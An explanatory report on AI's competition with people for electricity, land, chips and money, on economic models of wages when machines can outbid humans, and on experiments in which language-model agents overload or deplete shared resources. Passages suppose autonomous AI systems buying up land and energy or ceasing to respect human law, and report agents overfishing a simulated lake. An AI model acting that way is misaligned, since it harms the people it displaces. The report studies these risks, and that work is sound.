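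Data centres compete with housing and other businesses for land near cities. Councils can rezone farmland fairly quickly, but they can't create another plot beside an existing substation. The price of the land doesn't reflect the harm to neighbours, including noise and light. The Water Foundation says local tax incentives can be poor value because data centres create few permanent jobs.

### Chips and money

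Households don't need the specialised processors that AI companies buy, so the two compete mostly for components and factories. AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory, made of memory chips stacked to move data quickly. This memory became scarce in the six months before April 2026, and the IEA expected the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Kauf also lists advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, as a bottleneck.

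Manufacturers make the high-bandwidth memory used for AI from the same kind of silicon wafers as the ordinary memory in phones and laptops. When they use more wafers for AI, they have fewer for everything else until they can expand their factories, which takes years. People who buy phones and laptops may then pay more or get less memory for the same price. For most of them this is a nuisance, much less serious than losing heat or water.

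AI companies also compete for money. The largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise by another 75% in 2026. Five companies now invest more than the world invests in oil and gas production. They can no longer fund all of this spending themselves, so they also raise money from lenders and investors who could have financed something else. If investors lose confidence, demand for electricity and chips will grow more slowly.

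### Is the burden small or temporary?

Data centres still take a small share of national and world electricity, and a very small share of water and land. They can even make electricity cheaper where a grid has spare capacity. If a grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours, each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents of those costs. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours, each has to cover only 8 cents. Kauf compared demand and retail prices in US states, Europe and Asia between 2019 and 2024, and concluded that growth in demand does not necessarily go with higher prices.

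This works only while the grid has spare capacity, and PJM has run out. Retail electricity prices in PJM's region rose by about 49% over five years, compared with about 33% nationally, according to Heatmap News figures cited by Industrial Info Resources. The national figure suggests that much of the increase would have happened anyway.

Some analysts think PJM is more to blame than data centres. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstructed the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. They estimate that errors in the model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells energy models, so they have a commercial interest in finding fault with PJM's. Their explanation is still compatible with the monitor's. If the model overstates how much capacity is needed and data centres use up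 the spare supply, correcting either problem could lower the same bill. The $12 billion and the $29.4 billion may overlap, so it would be wrong to add them together or subtract one from the other.

Another possible cause is power companies exploiting a shortage to overcharge. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026) found that PJM's energy market, where electricity itself is sold, produced competitive results in the first nine months of 2026. In the capacity auction, however, a few suppliers had enough market power that PJM limited what existing power stations could charge.

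High prices may be temporary, because supply could catch up or demand could fall short of forecasts. Developers often cancel projects, and PJM lowered its forecast after the December 2025 auction, according to the consultancy Charles River Associates. But the auctions have already set capacity prices through May 2029, so customers face about two and a half more years of high prices. The monitor calls the effects on customers "not reversible" in E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026). It accepts that supply would eventually have tightened without data centres, but says the market would have had time to respond.

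PJM's forecasts don't suggest early relief either. Lahvis and colleagues report that PJM expects its summer peak demand to rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030 and 222 by 2036. The increase by 2030 is 27 gigawatts, while the region's latest auction attracted about half a gigawatt of new supply.

### Rules for large users

The simplest protection is a price cap, which PJM adopted after an agreement with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. PJM estimates that without the cap, the price in the December 2025 auction would have been $523 instead of $333.44. The cap saves customers money immediately, but high prices are one of the few incentives to build the new power stations that might end the shortage, and PJM warns that capping them can discourage that investment.

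A tariff for large users can make a data centre pay for a minimum share of the power it reserves, even if it uses less. If it reserved 70 megawatts and the minimum were 80%, it would owe for 56 megawatts even if it used only 20, and other customers would carry much less of the risk. The state or utility could also require the developer to pay for its own substation in advance, or to leave a deposit that it loses if it cancels.

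The monitor wants to go further and take data centres out of the main capacity auction. They would first have to try to arrange their own power stations, and those that couldn't would buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price rises due to data centres. Bowring says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because everyone pays the same auction price and the companies could raise other customers' bills even if they paid their own in full.

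PJM has instead tried to arrange an emergency purchase of extra capacity. It warned that the plan would succeed only if states protected households from bearing data centres' costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity, then approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay. By 30 September, PJM had postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). In November, state consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to delay its next regular auction as well, until it removed data centres from the forecast. They said that holding the auction in December could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

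Under compulsory curtailment, large users must cut their demand in a shortage so that others don't go without. In the town, the computing site would drop from 70 megawatts to 40 whenever homes needed their full 60. If the utility could rely on this, it wouldn't need to build or reserve capacity for the other 30 megawatts. Many computing jobs can wait a few hours, and batteries or generators on the site can cover others. The IEA suggests offering data centres a faster grid connection if they agree to such limits.

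Data-centre owners have reasons to resist curtailment, since idle chips earn nothing and some customers need uninterrupted service. In October 2025, Utility Dive reported that PJM had dropped a proposal for "non-capacity-backed load", under which some large users would have had no reserved capacity and been the first to cut back. Most of the companies and groups that PJM consulted had opposed it. PJM's board returned to the idea the following summer, when it proposed new curtailment plans for data centres, according to Howland (2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*).

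The Water Foundation recommends that companies report their actual water use and peak demand, pay for the infrastructure they need, and build where they can use recycled water. Annual figures alone would not show how much water they use on hot days, when a town is most likely to run short.

By early 2026, dozens of cities and counties had passed moratoria (temporary bans) on data centres, and legislators in at least 11 states had introduced bills to do the same. In the first quarter of the year, local campaigns led to the cancellation of 20 proposed projects worth more than $41 billion. A moratorium can protect a town's water and land because those resources are local, but it does much less to keep electricity bills down. Every part of PJM's auction area had the same capacity price in July 2026, so a town that turned a data centre away would still have paid more if the developer had built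 it elsewhere in the region.

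## What happens when machines can pay more than people

Data centres have raised electricity bills on the PJM grid, but most households there can still pay them. Economists have asked whether the owners of AI could one day bid the price of energy, land or food above what most people can afford. This could happen through legal purchases alone. Whether it does would depend on what happens to wages, which resources stay scarce, and who owns those resources.

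### Comparative advantage

A common reason for optimism is comparative advantage. A person or machine has a comparative advantage in a job if doing it means giving up less than others would. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, illustrates this with a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary. The venture capitalist still hires a secretary, because typing would take time away from deals that are worth far more.

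The same reasoning applies to AI. In an example from Smith's 2026 repost of the essay, an AI using a certain amount of computing produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing would produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Suppose the human could produce $50 in any other job. With the AI as engineer and the human as doctor, the two produce $2,200. With the AI as doctor and the human in another job, they produce $1,050. The human should therefore see the patients, although the AI is five times better at it.

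Even someone who is bad at everything has a comparative advantage in something, so people and machines can always gain from some trade, but this doesn't guarantee people any particular wage. If an hour of a human doctor's work is worth at most $200 to a patient, the patient won't pay more just because the doctor's food and rent cost $300. Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that anyone can find work by accepting a low enough wage, and that the theory of comparative advantage is compatible with a wage too low to buy food.

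The guarantee is also relative to not trading. A farmer who dislikes the terms can go back to growing food for the family, but someone who owns no land can't, so even a bad trade may be better for them than no trade.

### Smith's argument and its exception

Smith argues that human work can remain well paid because AI depends on a limited supply of computing power that human brains don't need. The owners of that computing power will put it to the most valuable uses and leave other work to people, including many jobs similar to those of 2024. If AI also makes society enormously rich, customers may happily pay $300 for a haircut.

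The usual objection is that computing will become so cheap that AI can do the haircuts as well. Smith replies that more AI creates more wealth, which increases demand for AI, so diverting AI from its best use always has an opportunity cost. In Smith's view, this cost rises without limit as AI produces more.

The argument works only if whatever limits AI doesn't also limit people, so Smith makes an exception for energy that could be used to produce more computing. AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people can't afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. Smith compares this to what happened to horses when motor vehicles arrived. Horses were still good at pulling things, and their feed had become cheaper, but the city land used for stables and the human effort of looking after them had more profitable uses.

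People have lost resources to richer buyers too. Agribusiness uses most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. Smith also mentions that a famine in India killed millions in the late 1800s, and that growing cash crops for distant buyers probably made it worse.

Smith doubts that AI will cause anything similar, partly because most governments would step in and partly because energy is not the main obstacle to producing more computing power. According to a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over the long run, so the rising cost must come from other bottlenecks. If chips remain the limit, they will also limit how much energy AI's owners can use, however much they can pay for it.

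By 2026 Smith was giving the exception more weight. In his introduction to the repost, he describes the economic danger of AI as the loss of land and energy more than the loss of jobs. He supports some legal limit on data centres, though not necessarily the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

### A day's wage and a day's energy

Suppose a person needs 3 units of energy a day for food, heating and everything else, and earns $5 a day. At $1 a unit, living costs $3 and leaves $2 to spare. Then companies build machines that turn each unit of energy into goods worth $3. As long as energy costs less than that, anyone with a machine can profit by buying more, so bidding pushes the price up to $3. Living now costs $9, and the person is $4 short.

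The person could close the gap with a wage of $9, which is an 80% rise. Owning a claim on 4/3 units of energy a day would also close it, because 4/3 units at $3 each are worth $4. The difference between the two remedies shows if the price rises again:

| Price per unit | Cost of living | Shortfall on a $5 wage | Claim that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $3 | None | None |
| $3 | $9 | $4 | 1.33 units a day |
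| $5 | $15 | $10 | 2 units a day |
| $10 | $30 | $25 | 2.5 units a day |
| $50 | $150 | $145 | 2.9 units a day |

The necessary wage rises without limit, but the necessary claim never exceeds 3 units, because someone who owns all the energy they need doesn't have to buy any. Someone who owns 5 units gains from the higher price, since their 2 spare units now bring in $6 a day instead of $2. The machines have made this owner richer, while a worker with the same job and pay who relies on the wage alone can no longer live on it.

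The example leaves out the cost of the machines, and it holds the wage and the energy supply fixed. Economists have built models to work out when wages would fall behind.

### Models with a fixed resource

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, assume that machines are perfect substitutes for workers. Output is F(K, H + M), where K is capital such as buildings and tools, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Doubling all three doubles output, and the wage equals the output added by one more unit of labour. In the short run, each extra unit of machine labour makes labour more plentiful, so workers earn less. The owners of capital gain exactly what workers lose, plus what the new machine produces.

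The later effect on wages depends on whether production needs a resource whose supply is fixed. If companies can build more of everything that production requires, capital grows to match the supply of machine labour and wages may return to their original level. Workers would then be no poorer, though their share of the growing economy would shrink. If production also needs land or some other resource that nobody can make, real wages fall and the owners of that resource collect the gains.

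In a version of the model that Barnett uses, output is A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where A is the level of technology, L is labour (human or machine), K is capital, W is land, and a, b and c add up to 1. Suppose c is 0.1, so that landowners receive a tenth of all income. If labour and capital both grow tenfold while land and technology stay the same, wages fall by 21% and land rents rise almost eightfold, so a day's wage rents a tenth as much land as before.

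Technology would need to improve by only 26% to bring wages back to their old level. But in this model, that improvement raises rents by the same percentage, so a day's wage still rents only a tenth as much land as it did originally. Innovation could therefore give workers better phones while still leaving them with smaller homes. It would protect them better if it also reduced how much land people need, for example by increasing the amount of food each field produces.

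Korinek and Stiglitz point out that competition for housing could hurt workers even if factories and data centres needed no land. Rich owners could take the best places near a city's centre, and workers would have to live further out and commute longer.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into small tasks of varying complexity and has machines take over the simplest first, instead of assuming that they can do all human work from the start. The tasks complement each other, so the work left to people can become more valuable as machines do the rest. Wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment in capital. If automation gets too far ahead, labour stops being scarce and a worker earns no more than the capital that could replace them.

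| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Wages keep rising |
| Machines can do every task within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do every task within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation, then slow progress on the hardest tasks | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
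| Automation at a constant rate without end, but with one resource in fixed supply | Wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25 |

The dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they depend on numbers the modellers chose. The last row matters most for competition over resources, because wages fall in that scenario even though people never run out of tasks. A fixed resource such as minerals accounts for 10% of output. Each new machine adds less output than the one before because it has to share the same minerals, so investors eventually stop adding capital. Automation continues and overtakes investment, which pushes wages down.

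According to Korinek and Suh, the decline could reverse if AI speeds up research enough, because better technology raises all incomes, including wages. They expect fixed resources to eventually hold back both production and research, but they do not model the two effects together. Slower automation would also help workers, but the economy would lose a growing share of its potential output.

### Wages when machines can do every task

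*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that some finite amount of computing can do any job that people do, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. It separates bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at its present level without limiting growth. Energy production is a likely bottleneck, while live entertainment may be supplementary.

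AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. Suppose machines did everything except plumbing. If the economy kept doubling, it would need more and more plumbing from the same number of plumbers, until it became worthwhile to have AI do some of it too. After that, a plumber's wage would equal the value of the computing needed to do the same work. If an hour of plumbing took 10 units of computing, each of which could produce $4 of goods elsewhere, plumbers would earn $40 an hour. People might keep some supplementary work, but they couldn't earn more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them.

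This supports only part of Smith's argument. Human work keeps its value because it saves computing, but the value of a unit of computing settles at a constant instead of rising forever. The plumber's wage stays at $40 while the economy grows, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10^18 calculations a second for one brain and 10^54 for all the computing that people might eventually build. At that rate, eight billion brains would total less than 10^28. Wages could keep rising if AI also improved technology, because each unit of computing, and each hour of work that saves it, would then produce more.

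Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Suppose a small group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what people used to produce. If their output there were worth more than their wages outside, the economy could raise its total output by letting them move. An efficient economy leaves no such gain unused, so workers must already earn at least as much outside. This result applies to workers as a group, and some could still lose. If the final advance needed to automate a trade comes suddenly, wages in that trade drop at once.

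The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land and energy, the zone has to compete with the AI economy for both, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument then fails. In the town with 100 megawatts, residents who gave up AI would still have to pay as much for electricity as the computing site was willing to pay.

Restrepo answers that AI will probably help to expand the supply of land and energy. Restrepo also argues that even if it doesn't, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and people own those resources "just as we own labor". The second answer is true of people as a group. But everyone starts with one person's labour, while many people own no land, so people who live on wages alone could face hardship even if total income rises.

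The energy example fits Restrepo's formula if a machine needs 5/3 units of energy to do the person's daily work. At $3 a unit, an employer could replace the person for $5, so the wage can't go higher. In this version the wage rises with the price of energy, but so does the cost of living, and the person always earns five-ninths of what they need. Barnett argues more generally that wages in a human economy can't stay below subsistence for long because the supply of workers would shrink, but that machines that need less energy than a person could go on working for less than a person can live on.

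### Do cheap goods make scarce ones more expensive?

If AI makes manufactured goods and software very cheap, people might spend the savings bidding against each other for houses. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, September 2026) shows that this happens only under certain conditions. It models an economy with a good that machines make ever more cheaply, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a basic resource that people can either use directly or turn into the automated good. The model has no wages, so it isolates the effect of spending and ownership.

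Total rent on the scarce good rises only if total spending on automated goods falls. Suppose people have 100 units of the basic resource, spend 40 on automated goods and use the other 60 directly. If they value land and direct use of the resource equally, the rent on land is also 60. If automated goods then become 90% cheaper and people buy five times as many, they spend only 20 on them, and rent rises to 80. If they buy ten times as many, they still spend 40, and rent stays at 60. If they buy fifteen times as many, they spend 60, and rent falls to 40.

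Song's result shows that automation doesn't always make land more expensive, but it may not apply to electricity. In Song's model, producing the automated good uses none of the scarce good. Data centres use both land and power, so if people buy fifteen times as many AI services, they may push up the price of electricity. Song also assumes perfect competition, and notes that companies with market power could keep prices high even when their costs fall.

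In the model, each person's access to a scarce good such as land depends on their share of purchasing power and the share of that good they own. If people again value land and the basic resource equally, the two shares count equally. Someone with 1% of purchasing power and no land gets to use 0.5% of the land, and someone with 1% of both gets to use 1%. Dividing land equally therefore doesn't always make access more equal. In a simulation of 200 people, an equal division halved inequality in access when the people with the most land also had the most purchasing power, but created inequality when differences in land had exactly offset differences in purchasing power.

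Scarce computing may not stay valuable either. If better technology keeps increasing what a fixed stock of chips can produce, the rent on the chips can fall almost to zero. The rent persists if there is a hard limit on how much the chips can produce and people want more than that.

### More supply and new work

If energy supply can grow quickly, the second condition for dangerous competition, slow supply, no longer holds. In the energy example, anyone who could generate a unit for $1 would do so as long as it sold for $3, and the price would fall back towards $1. Supply has plenty of room to grow, since people use only about 0.1% of the energy that Earth receives from the sun, according to Korinek and Stiglitz. But power stations and grid connections take time to build, and people can't wait years for heating and food.

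Barnett expects technology to stay ahead of scarcity for many years, but not forever. Even 1% annual growth in productivity would multiply it by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth must slow at some point, after which fixed resources would pull wages down. For the next few decades, the more relevant worry is that AI workers could multiply faster than the railways, factories and other infrastructure that make work productive. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

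Smith's point about chips is about a different condition, overlapping need. A data centre with no spare chips has no use for another megawatt, so a chip shortage limits how much its owner will bid for power. The shortage doesn't prevent competition altogether, since electricity capacity in PJM became much more expensive while memory chips for AI were scarce.

New kinds of work would protect people by letting them earn enough to outbid machines, which would remove part of the fifth condition, weak protection. Smith notes that the typical American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, despite decades of automation, and that jobs such as digital media marketing didn't exist in 1950. Korinek and Suh doubt that new job titles will be enough. They argue that a new job usually recombines small tasks people already did, so AI that can do all those tasks could do the new job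 too.

Jobs that customers or voters want a human to do would be safer. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Their result about fixed resources assumes that the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero, so a large enough set of permanently reserved jobs could keep wages up. But these jobs might not stay reserved. If AI judges were clearly fairer, for example, people might no longer accept human ones.

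### Living from property

If people own part of the scarce supply, their income rises with its price. Ownership also removes the condition of weak protection, and unlike a wage, the income doesn't depend on the owner being useful. Owners who refuse to sell at any price also remove the third condition, machines' access to the supply. Horses owned nothing, so they could neither earn this income nor refuse to sell.

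In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares people's position in a future with far more capable robots to that of retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care mostly about whether the inhabitants will respect their property. Hanson argues that if robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, people's "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world.

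Hanson's retirees need to own property to start with, and the robots have to keep obeying the law once they no longer need people. Whether they do depends partly on bargaining power. Hanson acknowledges in another post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, that richer newcomers could outbid people's descendants for scarce goods such as homes with a sea view, so even people whose property is secure could lose some things they care about. Someone who owns energy but rents a home would still be affected by rising land prices.

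People might also sell what protects them. Korinek and Stiglitz consider a future in which AI systems operate independently and buy resources for themselves. At first these systems mostly buy things like silicon, which people hardly miss, and people benefit from the trade. Later they bid up the prices of land and energy. The human population could then fall even if nobody starved, because many people might decide they couldn't afford to raise children.

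Korinek and Stiglitz suggest limiting people's right to sell land or other scarce resources to AI systems. People may be less patient than the systems, and the systems might offer more for a resource than another person would because they could earn more from it. Someone with a permanent claim on 3 units of energy a day could sell it for a large sum when energy costs $3, then be unable to buy it back when energy costs $10. Because people use energy up, protecting their access to it would require a permanent right to a daily amount, or an income that rises with the price.

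### Redistribution

Governments could give people without property a share of what the owners gain. Taxing a resource in fixed supply is unusually efficient because the tax can't reduce the amount available. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that such a tax could in principle leave everyone better off than before the machines. Suppose ten people like the one in the energy example live in a place that produces 100 units of energy a day, worth $300 at $3 a unit. Together they are short by $40, so a tax of about 13% on energy income would cover the gap.

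Taxing a scarce resource to fund payments to people works best for land. But power stations have to be built, and a heavy tax on their electricity could discourage investment and prolong the shortage. The payments would also have to keep up with prices. A fixed benefit of $4 a day closes the gap when energy costs $3 a unit, but if the price rises to $4, the gap grows to $7.

Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing its returns widely. Either would better protect people while still letting AI's owners buy energy. A legal limit on data centres' energy use would instead restrict access directly. It would protect even people with no money, but society would lose whatever the extra computing could have produced.

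Smith is confident that societies wouldn't let a few owners take everything while others die. The Indian famine is a reason for caution, because India was then under British rule and the people who went hungry had almost no say in their government. Redistribution is easier when the machines' owners are taxpaying citizens whom other voters can outvote. It would be much harder if the owners lived in another country, or if AI systems held the property and no government could make them pay.

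## What happens when many AI devices share a limited supply

Homes in the town with 100 megawatts could lose power just because everyone drew on the supply at once. AI devices can cause the same kind of shortage when they are only trying to charge their batteries or send a message, unlike AI agents that knowingly harm people to gain power.

Overuse can cause congestion or depletion. Congestion ends when the crowd leaves. If seven cars turn up at two charging points, most have to wait, but the chargers work just as well the next day. Depletion reduces the later supply. For example, fish caught this month can't breed next month.

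### Seven cars and two chargers

Suppose seven electric cars share two charging points, and software in each car decides every hour whether to go there. One or two cars can charge at once, but if more go, they block the entrance and none can charge. If the software in every car predicts a quiet hour, all seven go, so the prediction is wrong and no car charges.

Economists call this the El Farol bar problem, after a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) traces the problem to a 1994 paper by Brian Arthur, and the wider theory of congestion games to Robert Rosenthal in 1973. It also describes experiments in which people chose whether to enter a market with limited room. The number of entrants settled near capacity, although individual choices remained hard to predict.

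Johnson describes a hypothetical hospital ward where monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators from different manufacturers share one wireless channel. If too many transmit at once, critical alerts can arrive late or not at all.

A simple way to share the chargers is for each car to decide at random whether to go. If each goes with probability 2/7, two cars go on average. The chance that none goes is (5/7)⁷, or 9.5%. The chance of exactly one is 26.6%, and of exactly two, 31.9%. These add up to 68%, so the chargers are overloaded about 32% of the time. A probability of 1/7 would cut the chance of overload to 6.5%, but then only one car would go per hour on average, and much of the capacity would be idle.

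The 32% figure assumes that the cars choose independently. If all seven ran the same software on the same data and always made the same choice, they would overload the chargers in 2/7 of hours, or 29%. Overloads would be slightly less frequent, but each would involve all seven cars. The chargers would stand empty for the rest of the day, and no car would ever charge.

### Johnson's experiment

Johnson's March 2026 experiment tested whether more sophisticated agents do better than coin flips. Seven agents competed for a resource with room for one to six of them. They ran on six small language models from three families, with one model used twice. The models had 124 million to 410 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

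Each round had four steps:

1. Each agent's model received a list of how many agents had tried to use the resource in recent rounds, such as "3, 1, 2, 4", and gave a probability for each possible next number.
2. Code outside the agent added up the probabilities of all the numbers that would fit within capacity. The total, *q*, was in effect the model's forecast of the chance that there would be room.
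3. The agent tried to use the resource with probability *dq* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*), where *d* was its disposition, a number between 0 and 1. If *q* was 0.8, an agent with *d* = 1 followed the forecast and tried 80% of the time. An agent with *d* = 0 did the opposite and tried 20% of the time.
4. Agents that tried scored +1 if demand stayed within capacity and −1 if it didn't. Agents that held back scored +1 if the resource overloaded and −1 if it didn't.

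The agents never learned the capacity or how many competitors they had. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Agents | Overload when the resource was scarce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin flips, with probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents | Lowest |
| 2 | Identical models that learn | Highest |
| 3 | Different models that don't learn | In between |
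| 4 | Different models that learn | High |
| 5 | Different models that learn and form groups with similar agents | High, but lower than level 4 |

Johnson could calculate the first two levels mathematically. For the other three, he ran 20 simulations at each capacity, each from a different random seed (starting point). Each simulation ran for 500 rounds, and he discarded the first 50.

Learning and a mixture of models increased overload when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and reduced it when capacity was higher. The switch came at about the same ratio with 11 and 15 agents.

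Johnson attributes this to agents clumping together. At level 5, the seven agents typically split into three that followed their forecasts, three that did the opposite, and one on its own. Three agents that act together can't fit into two places, but they can fit into four. Forming groups helps in a shortage because it prevents larger herds. With 15 agents, level 5 had 11.9 percentage points less overload than level 4 when there were six places, and 8.9 points more when there were ten.

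When there was room for only one agent at level 5, agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of rounds, although the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. Johnson describes this as some individuals profiting from collective failure, but a "win" includes holding back during an overload. An infusion pump that sent no alert because the channel was jammed would therefore count as winning. Demand stayed within capacity in only 8.5% of rounds, so at least nine in ten of the followers' wins must have come from holding back. The followers' models probably forecast the crowd correctly, while the agents that defied their forecasts kept trying and created it.

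The comparison with coin flips is also uneven because the coin-flip agents have the ratio of capacity to population built in, and the learning agents don't. With one place and seven agents, coin flips overload 26% of the time, but some of the gap between that and the learning agents' 91.5% reflects missing information rather than too much intelligence. Johnson advises a city with seven cars and two charging stations to run "identical cheap firmware". Identical agents that learned did worst of all, so the firmware would have to use coin flips, and someone would have to program both numbers into it and update them when an eighth car arrived.

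Johnson argues that small models are realistic because many devices will have to run a model locally, without a reliable connection. But he expects those models to take up 1 to 4 gigabytes, and the largest one he tested takes up about 0.8. One of the model families he tested, GPT-2, dates from 2019. "Learning" changed only the disposition *d*, not the model. Johnson also wrote the rule by which agents formed groups, so the experiment doesn't show that devices would form them unprompted. The experiment involved no physical devices, and a car with an almost empty battery gains nothing by correctly predicting that the chargers will be full.

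### Do larger models share better?

Johnson cites an experiment from the month before to show that small models aren't the cause. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) put three or four agents into the same kind of game, using models such as GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These agents did know the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and two places, the larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for coin flips.

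This is weak evidence that size makes overload worse. The paper acknowledges that its 43 runs varied several things at once, including the sentence or two of instructions that gave each agent its personality. Personality mattered far more than size. In games where three agents, all using large models, competed for one place, overload was 25% when every agent was cautious and 89% when every agent was optimistic.

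Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. With four agents and two places, an overload occurs only when at least three agents try for a place. If overloads occur in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must take part in one in at least 54% of rounds. Yet the paper puts 19 of the 20 agents from its large-model, four-agent runs into a category whose members took part in overloads only 21% of the time on average.

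Newer models can do much better, at least in pairs. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in single-round games without communication, telling each agent that the others were copies of the same model. The benchmark was a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In two-player games that rewarded players for choosing differently, several small models did far worse than the benchmark because both copies made the same choice. Two newer hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the benchmark in nearly all types of game.

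Coordinating in teams was harder. In a congestion game between teams of two or three agents, most of the small models overcrowded the resource. When that game had three options instead of two, every model tested fell below the benchmark. The hosted models didn't play in teams because of the cost, so it is unclear whether their success with one partner would extend to many of them sharing a car park.

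### Robotaxis in a blackout

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused congestion among Waymo's robotaxis, which had to share the limited attention of remote workers. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area that day. At around 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume and replies slowed. Some vehicles sat at junctions while they waited, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, its vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some were due to ordinary traffic and other causes.

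*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the company's hotline, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday, and thinks it missed many more.

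Each vehicle's request was sensible by itself, and most got through without trouble. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the power cut gave hundreds of vehicles the same reason to ask for help at once, and the company had designed the confirmation checks when its fleet was smaller. Some robotaxis also blocked others. An article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular vehicles first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each one separately.

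Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in vehicles' requests to remote staff. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the vehicles more context and so reduces the number of requests they send. Both changes address the shared cause of the requests, whereas hiring more remote staff would only have raised the number of vehicles needed to overwhelm them.

### A lake that can run out

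Overuse does harm for longer when the shared resource has to regrow. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can manage such a resource, using a simulation called GovSim. In its best-known version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and talk. The remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If it falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

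Five agents can each take 10 tons of fish a month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. If they take 12 each, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. The next month's catch leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons, but only 40 are left, so they empty the lake.

Most of the 15 models tested in a simulated fishery in 2024 overfished. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs across the fishery and two similar scenarios, while many smaller models always depleted it in the first month. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. Adding a greedy newcomer to an established group cut GPT-4o's success rate to 33.3%.

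*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery version with three runs per model. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, kept the fishery going for 12 months in every run, while it collapsed within about two months under the smaller models. GPT-4o fished too cautiously, catching only 59% of what the lake could have supplied.

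Several of the weaker models also lasted 12 months when their instructions described what would happen if everyone took too much. Piatti and colleagues presented this as a form of moral reasoning. But the added sentence also gave the agents the largest sustainable catch, so it may have helped mainly because they no longer had to calculate it.

Larger models did better at the lake, but Mori and Johnson found that they did worse at sharing places. This may be because the agents at the lake can all safely do the same thing, catching 10 tons each, while at the chargers two cars must go and five identical ones must stay away. Sinishaw and colleagues found a similar pattern among the small models, which were much better at matching each other's choices than at making different ones.

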